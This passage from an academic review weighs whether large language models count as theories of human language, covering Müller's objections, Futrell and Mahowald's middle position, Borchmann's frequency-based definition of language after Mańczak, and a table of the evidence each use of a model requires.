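Müller has the stronger argument. The same code, trained on text full of sentences like "Someone laughed the man", would presumably learn to favor them, so the code alone does not explain the restriction. Wang and colleagues had to alter the training text to investigate why models avoid such sentences, which would have been unnecessary if the model were already an explanation. OpenAI also withdrew text-davinci-002 before Ambridge and Blything could give it the invented verbs, so nobody can now test its predictions on new cases. Ambridge and Blything's results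 still set a standard of accuracy that theories stated in words have yet to meet.

Chesi (2025), who defends generative grammar, denies that the models' success refutes the generative approach and thinks it supports several of that tradition's intuitions. Futrell and Mahowald agree that models may have learned the structures that generative linguists describe, and would count that as a striking victory for the theory. But they say the models' success alone doesn't support the theory, because the models come from a statistical tradition that generative linguists mostly rejected. Two of the commentaries found this middle position less moderate than Futrell and Mahowald claim, and Ármannsson and colleagues object that it rests almost entirely on English.

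Müller partly agrees with each side. He thinks Chomsky's claims about innateness are mistaken, but for reasons that predate language models. Psycholinguists had evidence against transformations by 1974, and it is biologically implausible that genes encode parts of speech. He says the models make innate grammar look less necessary but do not refute it.

He also doubts that they can replace typology, the comparison of the world's languages. Many languages have too little text to train a large model. Even where there is enough, researchers need linguistic concepts to know what to look for. They found dependencies between words inside BERT because Lucien Tesnière had developed the concept decades earlier. The cross-language experiments of Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues support this point, since they began with number, gender and filler-gap dependencies, all of which linguists had already described.

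### Language as the totality of texts

Both inferences would matter much less if there were no competence to infer. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) revives the views of the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. On this view, frequency organizes a language. Common patterns are rules, rare ones are exceptions, and errors that become common enough turn into new rules. A language model that has learned these frequencies is then, by definition, a model of language.

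Mańczak held that linguists should test an analysis by synthesis. Chemists know that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen because they can make water from them, and linguists should likewise be able to produce sentences from the parts they propose. Borchmann argues that language models pass this test, while generative grammar has never done so.

The definition is consistent, but it leaves out something linguists want to explain. Potts's "happy though" examples show that people accept some forms they have never encountered and reject others, so frequency alone cannot explain their judgments. Borchmann's appeal to analogy is reasonable, but a tendency to extend some patterns and not others belongs to speakers, and it is close to what other linguists call competence. Synthesis also proves less than the comparison with water suggests, because it shows only that a set of parts is sufficient to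 produce sentences, and people may use different parts.

### What each use of a model requires

Many of these disagreements arise because people use models for different purposes and then apply the standards of one purpose to another.

| Use of the model | What it is supposed to establish | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | why people's language is as it is | stated principles that could prove false, accurate predictions for new cases, and signs that people learn or process language the same way |
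| Existence proof | that a certain kind of learner can acquire a certain pattern | known training text of a suitable size, no built-in knowledge of the pattern, and tests that exclude shortcuts |
| Source of hypotheses | how people might do something | a mechanism confirmed by intervention in the model, then a prediction tested on people |

Misra and Mahowald's work on "a beautiful five days" comes close to a good existence proof, because they removed the phrase from a human-scale training text. The result supports the narrow claim that a learner can acquire some knowledge of this phrase from related ones. Poor performance by the models on Icelandic would not weaken that claim.

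Models have to meet the lowest standard when they are used as a source of hypotheses, since a wrong guess wastes only an experiment. Even Müller accepts this use, provided linguists check the hypotheses against human behavior. According to Futrell and Mahowald, it has worked at least once, when Yair Lakretz and colleagues studied how networks process sentences and correctly predicted something new about human performance.
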